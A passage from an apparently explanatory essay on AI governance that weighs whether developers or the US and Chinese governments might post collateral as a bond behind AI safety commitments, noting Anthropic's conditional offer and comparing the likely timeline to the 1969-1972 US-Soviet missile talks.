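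None of the developers' statements mentions collateral, and there is no public sign that American and Chinese officials have discussed it. Anthropic's offer comes closest to the conditions for a bond, because it depends on what rivals verifiably do. But Anthropic could still change its mind, as it did about its earlier pledge.

Governments may take a long time to start discussing bonds. The first American and Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles took two and a half years to produce an agreement, from November 1969 to May 1972, and neither country had to give anyone else control of its missiles.
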